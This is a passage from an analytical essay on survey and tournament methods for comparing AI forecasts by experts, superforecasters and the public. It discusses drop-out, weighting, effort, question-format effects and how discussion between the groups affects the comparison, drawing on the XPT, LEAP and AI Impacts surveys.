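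If leavers' average scores could be up to 0.10 better or worse than those of the people who stayed, drop-out could erase a lead unless it is larger than 0.10 times the sum of the two groups' drop-out rates. For a lead of 0.02 to be safe, the rates would have to add up to less than 20%. XPT's reported rates add up to 70%, so a lead there would have to be more than 0.07.

These bounds are for the average member. The full group's median forecast could be almost anything once more than half the members are missing.

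The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that experts and superforecasters performed about equally, but that result describes only the people who took part. Drop-out could have hidden or removed a gap between the wider groups. How much it matters depends partly on whether the scores include forecasts from people who left early. If they do, those forecasts are at a disadvantage because they are older than the others.

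A better check than guessing at the leavers' scores would be to compare, separately for each group, the first forecasts of people who left the XPT with those of people who stayed. FRI could do this because everyone filled in a survey before the tournament, and participants then forecast alone before they joined teams. If the two sets of forecasts were about equally accurate, drop-out would be a much smaller worry. The application form also contained forecasting questions, with a better chance of a prize for accurate answers, so FRI could extend the check to some of the people who applied but never took part.

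### LEAP starts from a list

LEAP's organisers listed the experts they wanted before inviting them, so we can see who said no. The full lists held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people completed at least one of the first three surveys, which is 7% if everyone on the lists was invited. The rate was about 11% for policy staff, 8.5% for both computer scientists and economists, and 3.5% for people in industry.

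By contrast, Murphy and colleagues invited 67 superforecasters and recruited 60. Roughly half of the members of the public they approached took part. LEAP's superforecaster group therefore includes nearly everyone the organisers asked, whereas only one in 14 of the experts they invited agreed to join. However, Good Judgment supplied the superforecasters' names and may have suggested people who were likely to say yes.

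The other 59 of LEAP's 339 experts presumably came from two additional sources, *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and recommendations from people already invited. The recommendations led to 172 more invitations. Recommended candidates had to meet the requirements of one of the original categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and recent graduates). This screening removed only seven of those who enrolled. Recommendations are an easy way to find experts, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

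The people who answered LEAP's first survey resembled those on the original lists in some ways and not in others:

| | Original list | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

Fame made little difference. The top-cited computer scientists who took part averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited. But people with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents as on the list, and staff of the leading labs less than half as common. (LEAP's definition of such ties includes working on AI safety, so its 28% isn't comparable with XPT's 42% who had been to a meetup.)

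LEAP corrects for this by raking. Analysts adjust everyone's weight until one trait matches its target, then do the same for the next trait. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so they repeat the process until all the traits match. If lab affiliation were the only trait, each lab employee would get a weight of 18/8 = 2.25 and everyone else 82/92 = 0.89. About two dozen lab employees would then represent nearly a fifth of the field.

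Murphy and colleagues report that giving less weight to people tied to effective altruism made no meaningful difference to the panel's forecasts. This is reassuring about the panel's overall forecast, but those people may still forecast differently from everyone else. Cutting their share from 28% to 14% changes the panel's average by only 0.14 times the difference between their average forecast and everyone else's. If they gave an event a probability 10 points higher than the other experts did, the panel's average would fall by 1.4 points.

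Weighting the experts has the same limit as weighting the public. The lab employees who answer surveys may be less busy, or less bound by confidentiality, than those who don't, and giving their answers more weight won't correct for that. LEAP applies weights to its summary forecasts but not yet to its statistical tests for differences between groups, and it doesn't reweight superforecasters.

Surveys of AI researchers often have low response rates. AI Impacts, a project that asks machine-learning researchers about the future of the field, had a response rate of 17% in its 2022 survey. Suppose that respondents gave some event an average probability of 10%. The average for everyone invited could be anywhere from 2% to 85%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. The true range is surely much narrower, but we can't tell by how much from the answers alone. Murphy and colleagues note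 that the survey's organisers matched some respondents to their answers from an earlier survey. Matching shows whether those people changed their minds, but not what people who never answer think.

A repeated survey also loses people. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third. The second fall was 7.2% among policy experts and 1.7% among economists, compared with 3.5% among superforecasters. FRI has first-wave forecasts from the people who left. As those questions resolve, it can check whether they were better or worse forecasters than those who stayed, as long as it still scores their answers.

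### Pay and effort

Those who stay don't all try equally hard. Some XPT participants complained online of teammates who barely took part or gave careless answers. One had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right, and someone forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Another participant admitted online to doing less than they had intended because everything took longer than expected. Their first forecast on one pandemic question took about 90 minutes. At that pace, the 15 questions the organisers asked each person to concentrate on would take more than 22 hours before any discussion.

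Researchers can count impossible answers before any outcome is known, so they could announce that they will exclude anyone, in any group, who gives more than two. They should also publish the scores with those people included, since people who rely on a group's forecasts in practice may get the careless ones too.

LEAP measures effort more systematically. Its superforecasters spend about twice as long on each survey as its experts, for half the money:

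| | Pay per survey | Median time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

LEAP tells experts to expect a survey of 30 to 40 minutes, and they spend roughly that long on it. The superforecasters spend much longer, and the fee is unlikely to be the reason. They may enjoy forecasting, want to protect their reputations, or hope to win LEAP's prizes for accuracy.

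The recorded times are probably too low for everyone, because the survey's timer pauses when someone leaves the page, even to do research. If superforecasters do more of that research, the real gap is larger than 46 minutes.

Superforecasters also write longer rationales. Murphy and colleagues found that 47% of superforecasters' rationales were over 100 words, compared with 25% of experts', and that 23% were over 200 words, compared with 8%. Length is only a rough measure of effort, since some people think hard and write little. LEAP also gives separate prizes for good rationales, so some forecasters may write long ones to win a prize.

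Comparing experts and superforecasters who spent the same time doesn't properly correct for effort, because knowledge also affects how long people take. An expert who works on mathematics benchmarks might need three minutes for a question about FrontierMath, while a generalist might need 20 to read up on it. Among people who took 20 minutes, the experts would mostly be those who found the question difficult, so the comparison would leave out the experts who knew most.

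Equal pay wouldn't equalise effort either. Many experts would probably drop out if they were paid $83, and superforecasters might work even longer if they were paid $167. Organisers could learn more by randomly varying the task within each group. For example, they could give a random half of the experts only three of a survey's six questions, for the same fee, and see whether those experts spend longer on each question and forecast it better. If they do, some of any lead the superforecasters have comes from extra work that experts could also do. If the extra time doesn't improve their forecasts, researchers can ignore the difference in time spent between the two groups.

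### Equally busy people from other fields

The commenter who proposed the openness theory also suggested that tournaments like XPT add a third group of people who are neither subject experts nor superforecasters but whose time is just as valuable. This group could include university staff and doctoral students in unrelated subjects. A survey of the general public can't replace it, because answering a poll takes much less commitment than arguing with strangers for months.

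Such a group would fill the empty cell in this section's first table, which is for people with no AI background who were not chosen for accuracy. If chemists recruited through the same call, for the same fee, gave AI forecasts much like those of the AI experts, knowledge of AI would be a poor explanation for the experts' forecasts, and the kind of person who volunteers would be a better one. If the chemists forecast like superforecasters, the experts' views would more likely come from their knowledge or the culture of their field. Once the questions resolved, the difference in accuracy between the chemists and the AI experts would measure what AI expertise adds, provided that similar shares of each group stayed to the end.

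LEAP already has something close to this, because its panel includes 68 economists, most of them professors, who get the same fee as the computer scientists and answer the same questions. So far, Murphy and colleagues have found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between the forecasts of the four types of expert. The economists aren't an ideal control group, because LEAP chose many of them for their work on AI and technology. But few of them build AI systems, so if the computer scientists turn out to be no better than the economists at predicting benchmark scores, technical knowledge probably doesn't help much with such forecasts.

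## How the wording and format of questions affect groups differently

LEAP's computer scientists and economists read the same questions, and so do its superforecasters and members of the public. That makes a comparison fair only if the wording affects every group in the same way. Suppose that experts and superforecasters forecast an event in one format, and that a second format lowers some or all of their answers:

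| | First format | Second format, if it lowers both groups equally | Second format, if it lowers only the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Gap | 8 points | 8 points | none |

If the second format lowers both groups' forecasts by eight points, the gap between them stays the same. If it lowers only the experts' forecasts, the gap disappears, and a researcher who had used only the first format might have reported an effect of the answer format as a disagreement about AI.

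An effect that both groups share can still change which group scores better. If events of this kind happen 12% of the time, the superforecasters are exactly right in the first format and the experts are exactly right in the second.

To test for such effects, researchers can give a random half of each group one format and the other half the second. They work out how far the format moved each group, then subtract one shift from the other:

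(experts' second − experts' first) − (superforecasters' second − superforecasters' first)

In the table, this comes to −8 − (−8) = 0 if the effect is shared, and −8 − 0 = −8 if it isn't. A result close to zero means the format isn't changing the gap. For very small probabilities, it's better to measure shifts in log odds, because a fall from 1% to one in a million is less than one percentage point but a huge change of opinion.

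Most of the evidence so far covers one group at a time, so it can show that a format affects answers but not whether it affects experts' answers more than superforecasters'.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found an enormous format effect in a survey of the public that it ran alongside XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of known odds. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "1-in-X chance". The median answers were:

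| | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both of the public's answers were lower by almost six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) when given as odds instead of percentages. In percentages, the public looked nearly as worried about extinction as XPT's experts (6%) and more worried than its superforecasters (1%). Comparing the public's odds with the tournament's percentages would make the public look hardly worried at all.

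The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from it which of them lowered the answers. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement proposed a way to separate the two. Some people would see the examples of rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Others would see odds with examples of more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The examples are responsible if answers are low whenever the examples are of rare events, and the format is responsible if answers are low whenever people answer in odds.

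It isn't known whether experts and superforecasters would react to odds the same way. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker in both groups, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another reader replied that a weaker effect could still be very large, and gave a hypothetical in which odds lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000.

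Those imagined reductions would make the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters. The median forecast for AI-caused extinction in the XPT was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Dividing the experts' figure by 10,000 gives about 1 in 330,000, and dividing the superforecasters' by 1,000 gives about 1 in 260,000. The original gap is a factor of about eight, so any format that divides the experts' answers by a number eight times as large as it does the superforecasters' would remove it.

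AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the AI researchers in its own survey, whose median for extinction or something similar was 5%, really meant a tiny number:

- Someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would probably round it to 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many researchers answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if those were also confused attempts at minuscule numbers.
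- Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who hadn't.
- As far as AI Impacts knows, only one study has found the effect.

The rounding argument is convincing for people who already have a number in mind, but weaker for those who make one up when asked. A percentage box may prompt them to answer between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths may prompt them to give odds of one in millions. Neither answer reflects a belief they already held. AI Impacts also says that, even if the effect is real, the lower answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones.

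### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

There is better evidence on AI researchers' reactions to another choice of format. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Every question about when AI would reach a milestone came in two formats, and each researcher got one of them at random for the whole survey:

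- With fixed years, researchers gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.
- With fixed probabilities, they gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's three answers and averaged the curves. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the average curve reached 50% after 34 years when researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, and after 17 years when they gave years for fixed probabilities. Researchers got their format at random, so the two halves should have had similar views about AI, and the format probably caused nearly all the difference. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found later dates with fixed years.

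A difference of this size could easily make one random half of the same profession seem to forecast much better than the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that machines have the same chance of reaching the milestone each year until they do. A median of 17 years then implies a 33% chance within ten years, and a median of 34 years implies 18%. If machines reach the milestone in that time, the fixed-probabilities half will have the better Brier score by 0.22. If they don't, the fixed-years half will have the better score by 0.08.

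It isn't clear why the formats produce different answers. The periods in the fixed-years format may make respondents think that decades are the natural timescale. Alternatively, respondents asked for the year when the chance reaches 10% may start by thinking about the near future. Both explanations are guesses, but researchers could test the first by offering some respondents 5, 10 and 25 years instead.

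The 2022 and 2023 surveys can still be usefully compared because each used both formats. The combined date for the milestone moved from 2060 to 2047. Even the format that gave the later date in 2023 put the milestone 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years implied by the combined 2022 forecast. Researchers therefore seem to have changed their minds about AI by more than the format can explain.

A comparison of researchers with superforecasters would be less reliable, even if both groups answered the same mixture of formats. AI Impacts surveyed only researchers, so its results don't show whether asking about fixed years would also double superforecasters' timelines. If not, the size of the gap between the two groups would depend on the question format.

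### Tasks and occupations

The same survey also asked about human-level AI in two different ways. Some researchers forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation:

| Researchers' combined forecast | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

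The 50% dates for machines being able to do every task and every job are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years. The dates should be close, since jobs consist largely of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Both questions asked what would be technically feasible, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the gap, although some respondents may have considered it anyway.

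Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, and the questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could well lead people to give a later date. A cleaner test would put both questions in the same position, with the same assumption about science, and vary only whether the wording was "task" or "occupation".

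Until someone runs that test, researchers should compare groups only on their answers to the same description. Comparing AI researchers' date for all tasks with superforecasters' date for all jobs could show a gap of decades even if the two groups had identical views.

Other changes in wording mattered much less. The survey had three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The first set no time limit, and 47% of those who got it gave a probability of at least 10%. That share was 41% for the version that added "within the next 100 years" and 51% for the version about a disaster caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the last figure should be no higher than the first, but the four-point difference is small enough to be chance.

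### LEAP's question about rapid progress

People can also misread what they are forecasting. LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress in 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The original paper by Murphy and colleagues instead reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that the world would most closely match that scenario.

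A share of votes and a probability are different quantities. Suppose that a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of panellists to recognise it and choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the expected share, so her best answer is 36%. If LEAP used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that share is more likely than 90%. The same belief about AI can therefore produce three answers:

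| How she understands the question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| The probability of rapid progress | 23% |
| The share choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 36% |
| The share choosing "rapid", scored by absolute error | 20% |

Working backwards from the published figure is just as uncertain. Let *s* be the share a forecaster expects, *h* the share she expects if progress is rapid, and *f* the share she expects if it isn't. Her probability of rapid progress is then

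(*s* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*)

A forecast that 23% of the panel will say yes implies a probability of only 4% that yes is correct, if the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to say yes when it is correct and 20% when it is not. The implied probability is 16% if the forecaster expects shares of 90% and 10%, and 23% only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and right. A forecaster who misread the question as asking for a probability and answered 23% also means a probability of 23%.

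This could produce a false gap between groups. Suppose, hypothetically, that experts and superforecasters all gave rapid progress a 23% chance. If the experts answered with that probability while the superforecasters gave the expected share, the superforecasters' answers would be 13 points higher, and they would appear to expect more progress. At least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading the question, but nobody knows how common the mistake was in each group.

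Bouchard (2025) pointed out the problem soon after the paper came out, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Connacher Murphy, the paper's lead author, first agreed to add that the figure referred to the "best matching" scenario, but defended presenting it as a probability. After further criticism, FRI corrected the paper in early December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies with the original wording are still online, so people may keep quoting the figure as a probability.

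FRI still defends asking forecasters to predict the panel's future votes. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so FRI couldn't score a direct probability or reward accurate answers, but it can count how many panellists choose each scenario. Murphy adds that most LEAP questions resolve in more ordinary ways and that no single question can do everything. This is a reasonable defence of the question, but it doesn't justify treating the answers as probabilities of rapid progress.

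FRI could get both kinds of information by asking for the probability directly as well, without scoring it. It could also ask what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and what share would choose it if progress weren't. Anyone whose answers didn't fit the formula above would probably have misunderstood something. These additions would make the survey longer, and the original question and its scenarios already took up more than three pages.

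The scenarios may also influence the answers. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argues that a minimum this high may lead people to expect more progress, and would have included a scenario in which AI barely improves. Murphy replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

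Both could be right, since people disagreed about what AI could do in 2025. Two forecasters who expected the same future might choose different scenarios because they disagreed about the present. FRI tested a version that described current abilities, but a longer survey can make answers worse. FRI could measure how much the scenarios matter by giving the extra scenario to a random half of each group.

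### Why groups might react differently

Superforecasters have the most practice at turning opinions into numbers, and have seen their answers scored. That should make them less likely to confuse a probability with a share of votes or to pick 5% just because it sounds small. But their practice comes mostly from questions with probabilities that aren't tiny, so it may not help them tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

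People who know a subject well may still find it hard to state probabilities. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts had difficulty with three established formats. When marking probabilities on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, they seemed inclined to space their marks neatly. Another method asked them to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, which they found very hard or even impossible because the cancer was so rare in the Netherlands. A third used lotteries, which often described rare or unethical situations that they struggled to imagine. The researchers then designed a scale marked with both words and numbers, which worked well and let the experts give many probabilities in little time. A suitable format can therefore remove much of the difficulty. The study had no group of generalists, so we can't tell from it whether experts have more trouble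 than other people.

Existing opinions may also affect how people respond to the format. An AI safety researcher who has said "10%" in public for years will probably give that answer in any format, while an economist who is thinking about extinction for the first time may depend more on the examples. The experts in one panel could therefore react as differently from each other as from the superforecasters. In the AI Impacts data, researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median for extinction, 5%, as everyone else. But they all answered in percentages, so this doesn't show that the two groups would react alike to odds.

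Technical terms could mislead both groups. Generalists may not know what a benchmark measures, and experts may be so used to a term's usual meaning that they overlook a special definition. For example, AI Impacts counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any lab chooses to. A robotics researcher who overlooks this definition might answer about robots that people can buy.

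Superforecasters may also read resolution rules more carefully, because they have lost points by missing details before. LEAP's timings show that they spend longer on each survey, but not how they use the time. All these explanations are still conjecture. Studies have measured how wording and format affect AI researchers and the public, but not whether superforecasters react less strongly.

### Running the test

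This kind of test compares forecasts with each other, so luck in how events turn out doesn't affect it. Researchers can run it before any question resolves, and adding people makes it more precise even with only one question.

LEAP has enough participants to detect a large difference in how question format affects experts and superforecasters. Suppose FRI randomly assigned 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, the numbers in LEAP's second wave, to answer an extinction question in either percentages or odds. Assume that people's log odds have a standard deviation of 2 within each format. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the odds format lowered one group's odds by a factor about five times as large as the other's. An effect large enough to erase the eightfold gap in XPT would therefore be within the test's range. Doubling the number of experts would reduce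 the smallest difference detectable at that 80% rate only from 5.0 times to 4.7 times, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of superforecasters.

The test would be more precise if everyone answered in both formats, because each person's two answers could then be compared. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, the test could detect about a 1.7-fold difference. People might remember their first answer and try to be consistent, which would hide part of the effect, so the two surveys should be some time apart.

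For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online and asked them to forecast numerical quantities as probabilities or as quantiles (values such as the 25th percentile). Everyone answered two sets of questions in the first survey and again in the fifth with the formats swapped, and answered three other sets in between. The researchers randomized the order of the sets. Repeating the study with experts and superforecasters would show whether switching formats changes one group's forecasts more than the other's. Murphy says LEAP includes its own tests of wording and format, and that the results will follow.

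These tests can show that a format affects groups differently, but not which format gives more accurate forecasts. FRI regards that as an open problem for small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and validating better ways to ask for small probabilities as one of five topics for future research.

Researchers could start with unlikely events that resolve within a year. Suppose people give each of 200 independent events a 5% chance when they answer in percentages, but 1 in 1,000 when they answer in odds. About ten of the events should happen if the percentages are right, and probably none if the odds are right. If none or only one happens, the percentages were almost certainly too high. But the test couldn't show whether 1 in 1,000 was better than 1 in 15 million, because most likely none of the events would happen in either case.

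## What happens when the groups read and argue with each other

Discussion can improve forecasts, because people know different things and can correct each other's mistakes. It also spoils a comparison, because each group's later forecasts partly reflect what the other group knows. Suppose two groups get these average Brier scores on AI questions:

| | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting alone | 0.15 | 0.19 |
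| After reading each other's reasons | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The generalists caught up by reading what the experts wrote, and without it they would go back to 0.19. A minister who saw only the second row might miss this and decide that he didn't need the experts.

When the groups influence each other, the gap between their scores can also shrink without closing. If each group moves a share *w* of the way towards the other's forecast, the sum of the two forecasts stays the same and the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − 2*w*. The gap in Brier scores is (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b* − 2*o*), as shown earlier, so it is also multiplied by 1 − 2*w* on every question, whatever the outcome.

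The usual significance test gives the same result as before, because the average gap and its standard error shrink together. But an equivalence test can be badly misleading. Suppose the groups' scores differ by 0.05 when they work alone, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each group then moves 40% of the way towards the other. The gap falls to 0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.03. With 38 questions, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.018. This is within the earlier margin of 0.02, so researchers would call the groups equivalent.

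### XPT's four stages

XPT brought its groups together gradually:

| Stage | Who worked together | What participants could read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | No other participant's forecasts |
| 2 | Experts with experts, superforecasters with superforecasters | Forecasts and reasons from their own kind |
| 3 | Experts with superforecasters | Forecasts and reasons from both kinds |
| 4 | Mixed teams | Reasons from other teams as well |

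The stages were modelled on the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. But XPT's participants weren't necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and they saw each other's forecasts and reasons earlier than in many Delphi exercises. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They could update their forecasts until 31 October 2022.

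The first two stages allow a fair comparison. Stage 1 compares people working alone, and the end of stage 2 compares experts advised by other experts with superforecasters advised by other superforecasters. From stage 3 onwards, each group's forecasts may reflect what it learned from the other.

When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced in 2025 that the groups were about equally accurate, it didn't specify which stage's forecasts it had scored. If it scored the stage 1 forecasts, experts and superforecasters did about equally well without help from each other. If it scored the final forecasts, one group may have learned from the other, and the many experts who dropped out may also have affected the result. FRI could settle this using the forecasts and outcomes it already has, by publishing each group's scores for the end of each stage and including only people who completed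 all four.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' forecasts well. The aim was to reward reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This is much better than rewarding any change of mind, because misleading arguments can change minds too. Nobody can measure accuracy on a question about 2100 in time to pay a bonus, so organisers need a substitute, such as how well people predict each other's forecasts.

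Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had proposed a version of that substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Teams get their scores within days, even on a question about 2050. They should do best by thinking hard about the question, because they expect the other team to do the same. But if the teams can talk, they can agree on a number and both get perfect scores without thinking about the question. Karger and colleagues say the rules must prevent this kind of collusion. A tournament that encourages its groups to argue with each other therefore can't use them as the separate teams for reciprocal scoring.

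### Four months with little movement

Morris and FRI report that participants disagreed nearly as much after the discussion as before it on the questions that had divided them most, such as whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. FRI had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together. Participants wrote more than five million words, but even the most active ones rarely changed their minds.

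If an expert and a superforecaster who held their groups' median forecasts for AI-caused extinction (3% and 0.38%) had given each other's opinion the same weight as their own, averaging the log odds would have moved both to about 1.1%. That would have nearly tripled the superforecaster's forecast and cut the expert's by almost two-thirds.

In their 2025 journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically and updated on it. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when there was little risk of an embarrassing score. Two findings fit this explanation. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range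 forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding could also arise without any bias, because someone who thinks the danger will come from systems far beyond anything likely by 2030 should give ordinary forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100. Both findings also concern the worried participants, so they explain less about why superforecasters didn't change their forecasts. In a better test, organisers would tell a random half of the teams within days how well they had predicted other people's forecasts, and give the rest no feedback. If the fear of a bad score makes people more open to argument, the teams that get feedback should change their forecasts more.

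Participants gave more practical reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One blamed fading effort, because experts and superforecasters met only after months of work, and the rules no longer required people to post on the forum. He later added that other causes were stronger, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another had wanted to set up calls, and said they had never had a really good conversation in a comment thread where replies came hours or days apart. A third said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by then. Their team felt like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and they thought teams of three to five would have worked better.

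These complaints suggest that XPT wasn't a very strong test of what discussion can do, but a smaller follow-up study suggests that better discussion might not have produced agreement. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes the study in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez. It brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried side put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In Karger's judgement, they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but they converged very little. He thinks different long-run expectations and more general differences in outlook explain the disagreement better than poor engagement does.

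The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they may have been harder to persuade than typical experts and superforecasters. Still, the study is some evidence that a better forum would not have led XPT's participants to agree.

Contact between the groups may still have harmed the 2025 comparison. The evidence of stubbornness is mostly about extinction and other distant risks, on which many participants had firm opinions. The 38 resolved questions covered things like hydrogen prices and benchmark scores, where even someone who won't budge on extinction may copy a colleague's figure.

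If the forecasts on the four AI outcomes were final, the wide gap between the groups shows that the superforecasters hadn't just copied the experts. They could still have moved partway toward the experts' forecasts, and only their own earlier forecasts would show whether they did.

### When people persuade themselves

Argument can also push groups apart. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side. Debaters became more inclined to believe factual claims that favoured their side, and more confident in its position. Because the assignment was random, their earlier opinions can't explain the difference between sides. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accurate beliefs was ten times larger.

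In this experiment, paying ten times as much for accuracy didn't cancel out the bias from paying for persuasion. Organisers of forecasting tournaments therefore may not be able to rely on accuracy payments to remove such bias.

Unlike debaters, XPT's participants weren't assigned a side, and they could change their minds at any time without letting down a team. XPT also lasted for months, while debaters prepare for a contest that ends the same day. But XPT's participants argued for things they already believed, spent weeks within their own group before meeting the others, and could earn a bonus for persuasive reasons. I expect some self-persuasion under those conditions, but we can't tell how much from the debating experiment.

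Arguing could have a large effect on a comparison between the groups even if nobody learns anything. Suppose that, working alone, experts forecast 20% and superforecasters 10%, and that arguing moves them to 25% and 8%. If the event happens, the experts' lead on the Brier score grows from 0.17 to 0.28. If it doesn't, the superforecasters' lead grows from 0.03 to 0.056.

Researchers could measure how much arguing for a side changes people's forecasts. They could ask a random third of each group to write the best case for a high forecast, another third to write the best case for a low one, and the rest to write nothing, and then ask everyone for a private forecast. The effect would be the difference between the forecasts of the first two thirds. Even asking people for their reasons might have a little of this effect, so it seems sensible to record their forecasts first.

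### Measuring the effect of teamwork

The Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, separated the effect of teamwork from the quality of the forecasters by randomly assigning them to work alone or in teams. People who choose to join a team may be keener or more sociable than those who don't, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference in their scores estimates the effect of teamwork.

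In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 982 of the project's forecasters and found that teams were more accurate than individuals. More cooperative teams also did better than less cooperative ones, but this is weaker evidence because nobody assigned teams to be cooperative, and good forecasters may simply be easier to work with.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams and prediction markets beat forecasters working alone by roughly 10%. If that means a Brier score 10% lower, someone who scores 0.20 alone would score 0.18 in a team. Earlier sections treated a difference of 0.02 between groups as worth detecting. A study that compared superforecasters in teams with experts working alone could therefore find a clear winner even if the individual forecasters were equally good.

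Superforecasters earned their reputation partly through teamwork of this kind. The project put its best forecasters into elite teams (five teams of 12 in the second year), so their later results reflect the help they gave each other as well as their individual talent. Tetlock and colleagues also wonder how well they would have done without the "super" label, which may have encouraged them to work harder. Making superforecasters answer alone is a fair test of their individual judgement, but it may underestimate how well a team of them would forecast for a client.

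To find out whether teamwork helps one group more than the other, a study has to randomise it within both. The scores might look like this:

| | Alone | In teams | Gain from teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Superforecasters | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Superforecasters gain more from teamwork, so their lead is 0.01 when everyone works alone and 0.03 when everyone works in teams. The Good Judgment Project couldn't make this comparison because its forecasters weren't experts on international politics. Its questions also resolved quickly enough for teams to learn from their mistakes, which isn't possible with a question about 2050.

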